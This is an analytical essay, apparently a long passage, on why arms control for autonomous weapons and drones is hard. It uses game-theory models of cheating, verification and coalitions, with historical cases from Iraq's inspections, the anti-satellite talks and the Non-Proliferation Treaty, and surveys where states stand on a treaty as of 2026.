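A large enough initial gain from cheating can make the threat of retaliation fail altogether. If *a* rises from 4 to 20, a state that fields the weapons alone gets 18 points a year. The discount factor then has to be at least 0.86 if its rival responds promptly, and at least 0.96 if the response takes four years. If the advantage would let a state that cheats win a war before its rival could respond, no amount of patience is enough, because the punishment would never come.

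This problem is worse for artificial general intelligence (AGI) than for most weapons. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated model, the race ends when somebody builds AGI, which could happen in any round. Cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and, in the meantime, both states do better when both are cautious than when both rush. As AGI's arrival becomes more likely, being first matters more and cooperation gets harder to sustain. A state that falls behind on drones can usually catch up, and both states then face the same choice over the next generation of drones. The exception would be a swarm that could destroy most of an unprepared force in its opening attack.

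### Agreeing on the terms

Even where the threat of retaliation would work, it only makes restraint possible. If each state expects the other to race every year, its best response is to race too, and this outcome is as stable as mutual restraint. To reach restraint instead, someone has to propose a limit and both states have to agree on what it is.

Patience can also make agreement harder to reach, as Fearon (1998) showed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Earlier writers had concluded that states would cooperate more readily if they expected to deal with each other for a long time. In Fearon's model, states first bargain over which deal to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. A long future makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also makes the terms matter more, because each side will have to live with them for years. So both sides bargain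 harder, and they may put off an agreement that both want.

We can put numbers on this by extending the earlier example. Two states are choosing between a treaty that limits how many autonomous drones each may field and one that limits how far the drones may fly. A state with large factories prefers the range limit, which would give it 1 point a year, while the limit on numbers would give it 0. Holding out means another year of racing, at −3, in the hope that the rival will give way. If δ is 0.5, winning a year from now is worth only 1 point today, so the state should accept the limit on numbers at once. If δ is 0.9, winning is worth 9 points, and holding out for a year makes sense if the chance that the rival will give way is better than one in three. If the rival makes the same calculation about its own favourite, both states hold out.

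In this example, holding out can be worthwhile only if a state's discount factor, δ, is above 0.75. If each side could detect cheating within a year, states with a discount factor between 0.40 and 0.75 would keep the treaty and have no reason to delay it. If cheating stays hidden for four years, only states with a discount factor of about 0.80 or more will keep the treaty, and all of those states are patient enough that holding out for better terms first could be worthwhile. Faster detection would lower the 0.80 threshold but not the 0.75 threshold.

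## Why is compliance so hard to check?

An armed drone that waits for a human to approve each target can look exactly like one that doesn't. Suppose two states agree that their drones will attack only with such approval, and one invites the other's inspectors to an airfield. The inspectors can count the drones and photograph their cameras, radios and warheads. But the difference is in the software, which a technician can replace in minutes, before the inspectors arrive or after they leave. So even an honest state has no easy way to prove that it is keeping the agreement.

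An uncertain chance of detection can deter cheating, but that chance must be higher when a state has more to gain. Suppose a state gains 4 points if it cheats unnoticed and loses 6 if the other side finds out. If the probability of detection is *q*, cheating brings an average of 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 4 − 10*q*. This is positive when *q* is below 0.4, so the probability of detection must exceed 40% to deter cheating. If cheating made a successful surprise attack possible and so gained 24 points, the threshold would be 80%.

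An outsider watching drones may not achieve even 40%. A spy would have to be in the right unit at the right time, and inspectors would need to see much more than the airfield.

### What inspection costs the inspected

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse to offer more access to inspectors because of a transparency–security trade-off: inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. The paper finds the common explanation for the failure of arms control, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can always offer more access.

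Their model has two states that disagree over some issues. The arming state could build a new weapon, and the monitoring state worries that it will. Each period, the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes costly action, which could be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to start a secret weapons programme.

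In a closed deal, the arming state promises not to arm but admits no inspectors, so the monitoring state relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The terms are:

- δ: the discount factor for one period
- λ: the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon
- τ: the chance that the monitoring state detects secret work that hasn't yet succeeded
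- *S*: what the two states together save by having a deal instead of arming or fighting
- *W*: what the arming state could get from a conflict once it had the weapon
- *V*: what it gets if the deal collapses before it has the weapon
- *k*: what one period of secret work costs

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of getting the weapon multiplied by the advantage it brings, minus the cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is the most the arming state can lose by cheating. Its reward for complying can't be larger than *S*, or the monitoring state would do better without the deal. The arming state loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because in the model everyone then learns of the weapon, or if the attempt fails and the monitoring state detects it.

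In an invented example, each period lasts a year and the disputed issues are worth 1 point a year, or 10 points in total with δ at 0.9. Without a deal, conflict leaves the monitoring state with 5 points and the arming state with 2, and destroys the other 3, so *S* is 3 and *V* is 2. The weapon would raise the arming state's share to 8 points. A year of secret work takes 0.2 points from that state and has a one in five chance of success. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 6 − 0.2, or 0.88, and the expected loss is 0.54 + 2.16τ, so the deal holds if τ is at least 16%. If the chance of success were three in ten, τ would have to be at least 32%, because the monitoring state would have less time to notice the work.

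If spies and satellites can't reach that level, the arming state can admit inspectors, which makes the deal an open one. Inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or arm than keep the deal, which is the security requirement.

Without inspections, the monitoring state in the example would get 5 points from a conflict. It might get more if inspections showed it where to strike. It could then take this year's point and attack next year, while the arming state could expel the inspectors and start building, which is worth 2.68 points to it. A deal has to give each side at least as much as it could get by breaking the deal this way, and there are only 10 points to share. A deal is possible as long as inspections raise what the monitoring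 state would get from a conflict to no more than about 7 points. If inspections raise the chance of detection to 50% and the monitoring state's conflict payoff to 6, both sides can accept them. If the only inspections good enough to deter cheating would raise that payoff to 8, no deal is possible.

### When a deal is always possible

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. The arming state would have no reason to refuse complete access, which would let the monitoring state see cheating as soon as it began and respond just as it would have without a deal. Neither side would be militarily worse off for signing, and both would save the cost of arming.

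The result depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a state can complete only a modest amount of arming before the other side can react. That assumption suits battleships better than software. In the example, even perfect detection stops being enough once the chance of getting the weapon within a single period rises above about 54%, because by the time the monitoring state sees the violation, it has lost its chance to act first. A state that already owns a thousand drones could change their software overnight. It might also keep the change secret until the first hour of a war, although they also assume that success becomes public at once. Full access would therefore not guarantee a deal on drone software, even if inspections gave away no secrets. The problem is smaller if the new software brings only a small advantage.

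### Iraq and its inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and the United Nations wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors anyway, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely because it believed the programmes still existed.

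Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed inspections to protect Saddam Hussein's life rather than hidden weapons. The United States was then supporting plots against him. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but the visits would also have shown how his guards protected him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

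American intelligence needed the weapons inspections in Iraq. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, and outsiders found out only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. So when Iraq refused access to inspectors, senior American officials took it as a sign of guilt. A state that is complying with limits on autonomous weapons might face the same suspicion if it refuses to open its drone software to inspection.

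There is strong evidence that Iraq feared the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off. This is less certain, because the US government was also trying to remove Saddam and might not have been satisfied by proof that he had disarmed.

States may also want to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might show how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. Ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. A military might similarly refuse to show its drone software if the software often failed in fog.

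Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in Iraq, in the years between the world wars, and throughout the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Why drones are an especially hard case

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the variation with two characteristics. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, a state needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, an inspector checking one weapon will also see much that is unrelated to that weapon.

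Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed character over time, so they counted 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian technology** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. States often reached agreements, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see. |
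| **Hard to tell from civilian technology** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States reached some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 cases: drones since 2006, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Almost every attempt at agreement failed. |

The one agreement in the last group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States can tolerate this because inspectors learn little at a nuclear plant about the state's tanks or aircraft.

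Drones were easier to distinguish from civilian machines before commercial competition made small drones cheap and both armed forces and businesses found many uses for them. Suppose a treaty bans armed drones and inspectors visit a civilian factory to check that it isn't making any. They may learn how many military drones of other kinds the factory could produce in wartime, and which building to bomb to stop production. They may also see a battery design that a foreign competitor would like to copy.

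A limit on autonomy is even harder to verify. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an observer can tell a military drone from a civilian one, but an inspector checking for human approval has to tell a military drone that needs approval to fire from one that doesn't. Large weapons have the same problem. An inspector can easily see that an uncrewed warship is military, but can't tell from its hull who decides when it fires.

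Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because proving compliance would mean revealing the inner workings of systems that armies and companies use for many other things. Their data show a pattern but can't by themselves prove its cause. Vaynman and Volpe judged each technology's characteristics themselves, and some agreements may have failed because governments didn't want them. The best evidence for their explanation comes from the records of particular negotiations.

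### The talks on anti-satellite weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Agreement on space weapons had been easier a decade earlier. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American intelligence was confident it could tell a scientific satellite from a bomb. Satellites then did only a few things, and military and civilian ones looked and behaved differently.

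In the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans replied that they wouldn't use it as one, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. The Americans also worried that Soviet satellites might carry hidden weapons.

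Closer inspection might have settled such doubts, but by then satellites also guided ships, gathered intelligence and supported precise strikes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that the information an inspection would disclose could "create an unacceptable risk". Later in the decade American officials still stressed the importance of on-site inspection but wouldn't accept it for their own space systems.

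Bad relations between the superpowers can't fully explain these failures. The first talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles. In 1987 they agreed to detailed inspections of intermediate-range missiles while the talks on satellites were failing. That comparison is strong evidence that the technology mattered. But most of the documents Vaynman and Volpe cite are American, and a government that wants to keep a weapon may find the difficulty of verification a convenient reason to refuse a ban.

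A drone may be able to attack with or without human approval, just as a spacecraft may be able to repair other spacecraft or attack them. Inspecting either one doesn't show how its owner will use it. Compliance is probably harder to check for drones, because a spacecraft has to approach its target, and others may see it coming.

### Records, software checks and built-in limits

One proposal is for each weapon to keep a log of who approved an attack, when, and what the weapon's camera showed then. A state could hand over these logs for inspection, but they would reveal where its forces operate, how fast its officers decide and what they consider a target. It could disclose much less by publishing only a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code computed from the file. If a dispute arose later, the state would show the log, and others could check that it still matched the code.

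The fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered the log since publication, but not that the log was true. A drone could record an approval that no human gave, or one that an overloaded officer gave without looking. The log shows only how a state has used its weapons so far, so it can't reveal a second version of the software that the state is saving for a war.

Inspectors could use fingerprints to check software too. They would agree on an approved version, then visit without warning and compare its fingerprint with those of randomly chosen drones. If a state had put forbidden software on 50 of its 1,000 drones, a random check of 50 would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. Sampling would therefore catch even fairly limited cheating, if the software stayed the same between visits and the drones reported their fingerprints accurately. A drone with forbidden software could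 be programmed to report the approved fingerprint, so the inspectors would need a chip inside it that both sides trusted.

Somebody would also have to study the approved version closely enough to know that it always waits for a human, and would learn how the drone recognises its targets and perhaps how to fool it. A neutral organisation could do the work and report only whether the software complies. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would avoid the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to trust the organisation to report violations and to keep out spies. After what happened in Iraq, a government might reasonably doubt that it could keep spies out.

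In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival would need to be confident that the systems it knows about are safe, that there are no secret ones, and that nobody has changed a system since the last check. These difficulties apply directly to weapons too, and hidden drones may be harder to rule out than hidden AI projects because they can be kept in a warehouse and don't need a large data centre.

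Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", which are weapons built so that they can't be used for a first strike. Their owner would have to make them a large part of its arsenal, prove that the limits worked and show that it wasn't building replacements without those limits. The locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons offer some precedent, but an active shield would have to stop the government that owns it rather than a disobedient officer.

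How hard compliance is to check depends on the kind of limit. A weapon that may fire only after an enemy attack has to recognise an attack. The enemy would have reason to trick it into missing a real one, and its owner might want to trick it into detecting one that never happened. Each side would also favour test conditions that it privately knew how to fake. A weapon that may not leave a certain area only has to determine its location. Patell and Guest expect geographical limits to be easier to verify and agree on, although an enemy that interferes with satellite navigation could make even those unreliable.

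Patell and Guest's paper offers proposals supported by simple models, and nobody has tested an active shield in a treaty. Some of their pessimism doesn't apply to ordinary weapons. They worry that a state with overwhelming AI could gain by breaking any promise, because no fine or loss of reputation would outweigh what it could take. A state that cheats on a drone agreement usually gains much less, so a realistic penalty may be enough to deter it.

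### Inspection after an incident

States could also agree to inspections only after something has gone wrong. If an armed boat sinks a ferry, investigators could recover its computer, read its log and try to find out who approved the shot. Armed forces would reveal almost nothing in peacetime, and the investigators would have a specific question to answer. Vaynman and Volpe similarly advise states to regulate how others behave with AI rather than which systems they own.

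They acknowledge that this method lets others respond only after the damage is done. The boat may have sunk, or its owner may reach it before investigators do. Investigators would also learn nothing about weapons that a state keeps in storage until a war begins. The method is therefore much better for investigating peacetime accidents than for detecting preparations for a surprise attack. Even after an accident, two governments that already blame each other would have to admit investigators within days, so they would need to agree on the procedure long beforehand.

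### Detection has to leave time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the development of advanced AI. The leader is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, a follower that resumes work at the end of the second year needs only 5.7 months. The leader then has less than half as long to notice and respond, even though the follower's visible position hasn't changed.

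In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 points from cooperation, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. As the time for a response shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%, which costs more. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

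The exact dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration. The model also leaves out what inspections reveal to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. Finally, 32% is just enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. A state that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, which may not reassure a government that fears a surprise attack.

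The link between time and monitoring does carry over to weapons. With Gan's payoffs, if a state has 12 months to catch a violation, inspectors who would take 31 months on average to find it are good enough. If the state has one month, the average must be no more than about 2.6 months, and if it has one day, about 2.6 days. No realistic inspection would be fast enough to catch an overnight change of software, so the agreement would have to ensure that such a change couldn't win a war by itself.

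Limits on visible hardware could help with that. Suppose an agreement lets two navies keep 50 armed uncrewed boats each. One navy could still make all 50 fully autonomous overnight, but it would need months to build another 500, and the other navy might see them in shipyards and harbours. Satellites can count large boats without revealing much that a rival couldn't already see. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 also relied on visibility, since spies and newspapers could report on a battleship under construction. Coe and Vaynman add that a cap generally needs less monitoring than a total ban, since a few extra weapons matter less when both sides already have some.

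Negotiators can sometimes design an inspection that reveals only one fact. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. A similar sensor might weigh a drone or detect explosives in it, but it couldn't show whether the drone waits for a human to approve an attack.

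This approach largely fails for small drones, because a shed can hold hundreds and a factory that makes them for farmers can also make them for an army. States could make cheating easier to see by banning the civilian version as well. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers could in theory have controlled mechanised armies between the world wars by banning all motor vehicles. That would have made violations obvious, but the great powers may well have found the damage to their economies too great.

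## What changes when many states of unequal strength must agree?

Dozens of governments can build or buy small armed drones, so two rivals can't limit them on their own the way the United States and the Soviet Union limited long-range missiles. An agreement might need 20 signatories, or 100, but it doesn't necessarily need every state, because some groups of states would gain by limiting their own drones even if others didn't. How large such a group must be depends on which states are in it and what the states outside it can do.

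### The smallest group that gains

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) extended the prisoner's dilemma from two players to many. The helmets in the title refer to ice hockey, where most players went without them. One player admitted that this was foolish, but he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't. He said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

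In Schelling's version, as in the original, each player does better by not cooperating, but benefits when more of the others cooperate. He uses *k* for the smallest number of players who would gain by cooperating even if nobody else did. If *k* equals the total number of players, only a unanimous agreement is worth signing. If *k* is smaller, a partial agreement can still leave its members better off than no agreement, though they will resent the free riders, who do even better by staying out.

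Suppose, purely as an illustration, that ten states could field autonomous weapons. Two are major powers and eight are minor powers. A major power's restraint is worth 6 points to every state, including itself, since its weapons could start a war that it didn't want either. A minor power's restraint is worth 1 point to every state. Holding back costs any state 7 points in lost military strength. No state would do it alone, because a major would give up 7 points to gain 6 and a minor would give up 7 to gain 1. Groups can do better:

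| Who holds back | Payoff to each state that holds back | Payoff to each state that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 |
| The two majors | 12 − 7 = 5 | 12 |
| All eight minors | 8 − 7 = 1 | 8 |
| Seven minors | 7 − 7 = 0 | 7 |
| One major and two minors | 8 − 7 = 1 | 8 |
| All ten | 20 − 7 = 13 | – |

The two majors gain by restraining themselves even if none of the eight minors does. Without the majors, the minors gain only if all eight restrain themselves, since seven would just break even. Schelling gave all his players equal weight, so *k* was a single number. When states are unequal, the number needed depends on which states take part.

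Once the majors have a pact, each minor gets 12 points by staying out. If all eight minors joined, each would get 13, a gain of only 1 point, but a minor that joined alone would get 6. The majors could try to compensate it for joining, but its restraint is worth only 1 point to each of them, so together they would offer at most 2 points to offset its loss of 6.

Schelling noticed that a coalition can also be too large. Suppose one minor joins the majors early because it is a close ally. The other seven would then gain nothing by joining as a group, because each would give up 7 points and get only 7 back from their combined restraint. By recruiting states one at a time, the majors could leave behind a group with no reason to join, even though all eight minors might have joined together. The majors could threaten to dissolve the pact unless the rest sign, but each major would lose 5 points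 if they dissolved it, so the minors might not believe the threat.

### When outsiders can spoil the agreement

The majors' pact works in this example because the minors' weapons make little difference to them. Suppose drones become so cheap and capable that unrestrained minors can threaten a major's ships and bases, and that by holding back, a major now loses 13 points instead of 7. If both majors hold back, each gets 12 − 13 = −1, so the pact fails even if they trust each other completely.

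Two minors could save the pact by joining, which would give each major 14 − 13 = 1. Those two minors would get 14 − 7 = 7, and the six outside would get 14. All eight would rather have this pact than none, but each would prefer that two others joined. Minor powers therefore have more bargaining strength when the majors can't manage without them. Saving the pact may be easier than these figures suggest, because each minor that joins also stops being a threat, which should reduce the 13 subtracted for each major.

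In Schelling's lighthouse example, shipowners who split the cost of a lighthouse can gain from it however many others use the light for free. Whaling is different, because if enough boats hunt without limit, whalers who hold back will be no better off for it, however many of them there are. Schelling also describes a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If 90 of 100 owners agree to operate only a third of the time, they have 30 vessels out at once, and the other ten, operating all the time, bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all would have to agree, because a third of 120 is already 40.

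The missile treaties of the Cold War depended mainly on two superpowers. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that these two could also take the lead on broader treaties, which made it easier for other countries to follow. Limits on small autonomous drones would probably depend on many more parties, because the number of possible owners is growing and any of them could undermine the others' restraint.

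Falling software costs are part of the reason. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to train a program to a given standard of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a drop of about 4,000-fold over the period. They also report that free equivalents of two prominent AI models, GPT-3 and DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Neither model is a weapon, but both cases suggest that a lead in software may not last long.

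The weapons have spread too. Zachary Kallenborn's *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, published by Brookings, discusses a United Nations report that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone "hunted down" fighters in Libya in March 2020, perhaps without a human choosing them. Türkiye denies using the drone that way, and what happened remains unclear. When Kallenborn wrote, about a year later, India had tested a swarm of 75 drones and wanted one of 1,000, and a South African company had revealed a swarm of 41-kilogram drones that could fly at more than 160 kilometres an hour.

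Major powers might try to slow this spread by controlling the supply of advanced chips. Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023 that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90% of the market for chipmaking machines. Such controls work best against a state that wants to train the largest AI models. A drone only has to run a trained model, which takes much less computing power.

### What different states want

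Real governments don't publish their payoffs, and their speeches are only a rough guide to them. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) confidentially interviewed diplomats from every regional group at the United Nations for *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They found that governments weigh many considerations they rarely mention in the negotiations, so the debate can wrongly appear to be only about whether to negotiate a treaty.

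A state that expects to stay ahead has the least to gain from limits. The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The United States may be motivated partly by confidence in its technology. Lamberth and Scharre advise Washington to keep American companies dominant in the most important parts of the chip supply chain and to constrain China's production of advanced chips. A government that believes it can hold back its main rival has less reason to accept limits on itself. Still, a state can pursue both chip dominance and limits on weapons, and Lamberth and Scharre also want the United States and China to lead other countries in discussing limits. Russia has no comparable lead in AI, so it probably has other motives. It is fighting a war with these weapons and may not want rules that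 its opponents could accuse it of breaking.

A major power might reach the opposite conclusion if it feared that cheap weapons would erode its lead. The country with the most aircraft carriers has the most to lose if a poor country's swarm can disable one. American officials take swarms seriously. Kallenborn cites the general in charge of the US Army's Futures Command, who thought defending against a very large swarm might require machine speed. But so far this fear has mostly led Washington to buy defences. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes almost as much money for stopping other countries' unmanned systems as for buying its own. Kallenborn suggests that a narrow treaty, for example on weapons that use machine learning to target people, might let major powers keep what they are afraid to give up while restricting weapons whose spread worries others.

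Some well-armed states already want to negotiate. According to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, 42 states, led by Brazil, called for negotiations. They included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not Britain. France and Germany have advanced arms industries, but neither can expect to outspend the United States or China, which may make rules more attractive to them.

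Most states could not win an arms race and would have to live with its results. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument halfway through the Geneva conference of November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that most of the states calling for a treaty at a UN meeting in May 2025 wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

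The number of states that support a treaty is a poor guide to how much restraint it would produce. A state that gives up a weapon it was never going to build loses almost nothing, but it doesn't make its neighbours much safer either. Pakistan has more at stake, because its larger rival, India, wanted a swarm of 1,000 drones. According to Stop Killer Robots, Pakistan was an early supporter of a ban, along with Costa Rica, Cuba and Egypt. A limit on both Pakistan and India could spare Pakistan a race against a richer opponent, but it would be dangerous for Pakistan to accept a limit alone.

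Exporters would lose sales as well as military strength. Türkiye told the experts in September 2026 that their work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that nothing in their report should restrict legitimate research and industry or require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Inspectors would probably need some of that code or data to check whether a drone waits for human approval. Israel, which makes the Harpy, was also among the countries reluctant to accept binding rules in November, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots*. Sales may not be its main reason, since it also has its own military uses to consider. Kallenborn credits Israel with the first use of a drone swarm in combat, in May 2021. Iran supplies drones to its partners too, but a treaty on autonomy could leave much of that trade unaffected,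 because a drone that flies to coordinates its operators set before launch doesn't select its own target.

Some governments have more to fear from rebels, terrorists or gangs than from another country's army. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that criminal groups and even individuals could buy or build some autonomous weapons, Alabama Public Radio reports. Kallenborn thinks students could make a simple one as a classroom project. In Sudan's civil war, cheap, remotely piloted drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in 2026, according to UN figures in the same NPR report.

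Armed groups won't sign a treaty, but states could still make it harder for them to get the more capable weapons by guarding stockpiles and refusing to sell to anyone likely to pass them on. These measures would do little to stop a group from assembling a drone from civilian parts and free software. A government that fears such groups may also want autonomous weapons to fight them, and so favour strict rules on sales but loose ones on use.

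### Ukraine

A smaller state at war may see autonomous weapons as a way to offset its enemy's larger numbers. Ukraine has fewer people than Russia and can't replace lost soldiers as easily. Software partly makes up for this by completing an attack after jamming cuts a drone's radio link, or by letting one operator supervise several drones. Such a state seems likely to resist limits more than almost any other.

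Yet LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet drawing on foreign press reports, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one in November 2026. The outlet doesn't quote a Ukrainian official or say which limits Ukraine would accept.

Ukraine may have three reasons for this position. Under the draft rules that the experts discussed in Geneva, a commander could still use an autonomous weapon if he limited what it may attack, where and for how long, so a Ukrainian drone that searches for tanks along a stretch of the front might well be allowed. Ukraine also depends on European governments, several of which want a treaty. Finally, supporting a proposal carries little risk if Russia is likely to block it.

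A treaty that Russia refused to join would be a harder test of Ukraine's reported openness, because Ukraine would risk being the only one of the two to limit its weapons. It might still sign if the treaty banned only weapons that its own commanders distrusted, such as drones that hunt people in towns. It would be much less likely to give up a drone that was stopping Russian armour. Ukraine's openness is therefore some evidence that a state can use drones heavily and still support rules, but weak evidence that a state at war would give up a weapon it finds useful.

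### Why minor powers may distrust the terms

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, has different rules for different members. The United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

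Critics of this bargain point out that inspectors check the promises of the states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear states' promise to disarm has no deadline. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. American and Russian arsenals are far smaller than at their Cold War peak, but nobody can make either country give up the rest. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and acquired nuclear weapons.

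The ten-state example shows what a minor power risks in such a bargain. If only the eight minors hold back, each minor gets 1 point and each major gets 8. If the majors later hold back too, as they promised, each minor gets 13. So 12 of a minor's 13 points depend on a promise it cannot enforce. The minors could threaten to leave if the majors broke their word, but they might not want to carry out the threat, because each also benefits from the restraint of the other seven. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted partly because a country without nuclear weapons may resent the five states allowed to have them and still be glad that its neighbour has none.

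Governments could write a similar inequality into rules on autonomous weapons without naming any country. Lamberth and Scharre mention a ban on all armed small drones, whatever their software, which other states could check more easily than a ban on autonomy. The ban would also take a cheap weapon away from minor powers, while leaving large uncrewed warships and aircraft to the countries that can afford them. Long and expensive testing requirements could have a similar effect if only a few militaries had suitable test ranges.

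Major powers would find it harder to win consent with incentives than they did with nuclear technology. Then, they could offer reactors and expertise that other countries lacked, but much AI software is already available to anyone. They might instead offer help with testing, defences against drones or some real restraint of their own. Restraint would probably persuade a minor power most, because it would also remove the largest source of danger.

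The major powers can reasonably reply that equal rules also affect states unequally. A ban on all autonomous weapons would take much more from a country with automatic guns on a hundred ships than from a country with no navy. A testing requirement can protect civilians even if it suits the state that proposed it. And a government that complains of unfairness may actually want to have the weapon or sell it.

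Minor powers may find it easier to judge these arguments if they take part in the drafting. Blanchard and Goussac found that legitimacy is among the things states consider. The UN held talks in New York in May 2025 partly to include delegations absent from the experts' meetings in Geneva, and at least 96 states took part, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025). Wider participation makes the process fairer, but it can't by itself make a major power accept what the majority wants.

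### Would a treaty without the main producers matter?

States that want binding rules could write them without the United States, Russia and any other producer that refuses, much as supporters of the landmine ban did. After the November conference, Løvold (2026) concluded in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules outside the CCW.

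Such a treaty could reduce some dangers directly. Two neighbours that both joined would have less to fear from each other, even if the countries that make the weapons stayed out. If many customers refused to buy weapons that lacked human control, a manufacturer might add that control to keep its sales, whatever its own government thought of the treaty. Members that host foreign bases could refuse to let non-members keep prohibited weapons there, which would affect the United States more than a country with few bases abroad.

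Timing is another reason to go ahead without every producer. The ICRC (2026) argues that rules work better before a weapon is in wide use, and Lamberth and Scharre agree that states may find it easier to give up weapons their militaries don't yet rely on. If supporters wait, armed forces may have built their plans around autonomous weapons by the time negotiations begin.

But a coalition without major powers is fragile. In the example, the eight minor powers gain only 1 point each, and they lose that gain if one of them leaves. A member that borders a hostile non-member has the most reason to leave, and its weapons may also matter most. Staying out can also become more tempting as others join. Schelling observes that a whaler outside a rationing scheme may catch more whales the more the others restrict themselves. An exporter outside a treaty might similarly gain customers that treaty members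 turn away.

The treaty might also fail in a war between a member and a non-member. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that compliance depended heavily on reciprocity, and that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. He concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare," though democracies were somewhat more likely to keep observing a treaty after their opponent had broken it.

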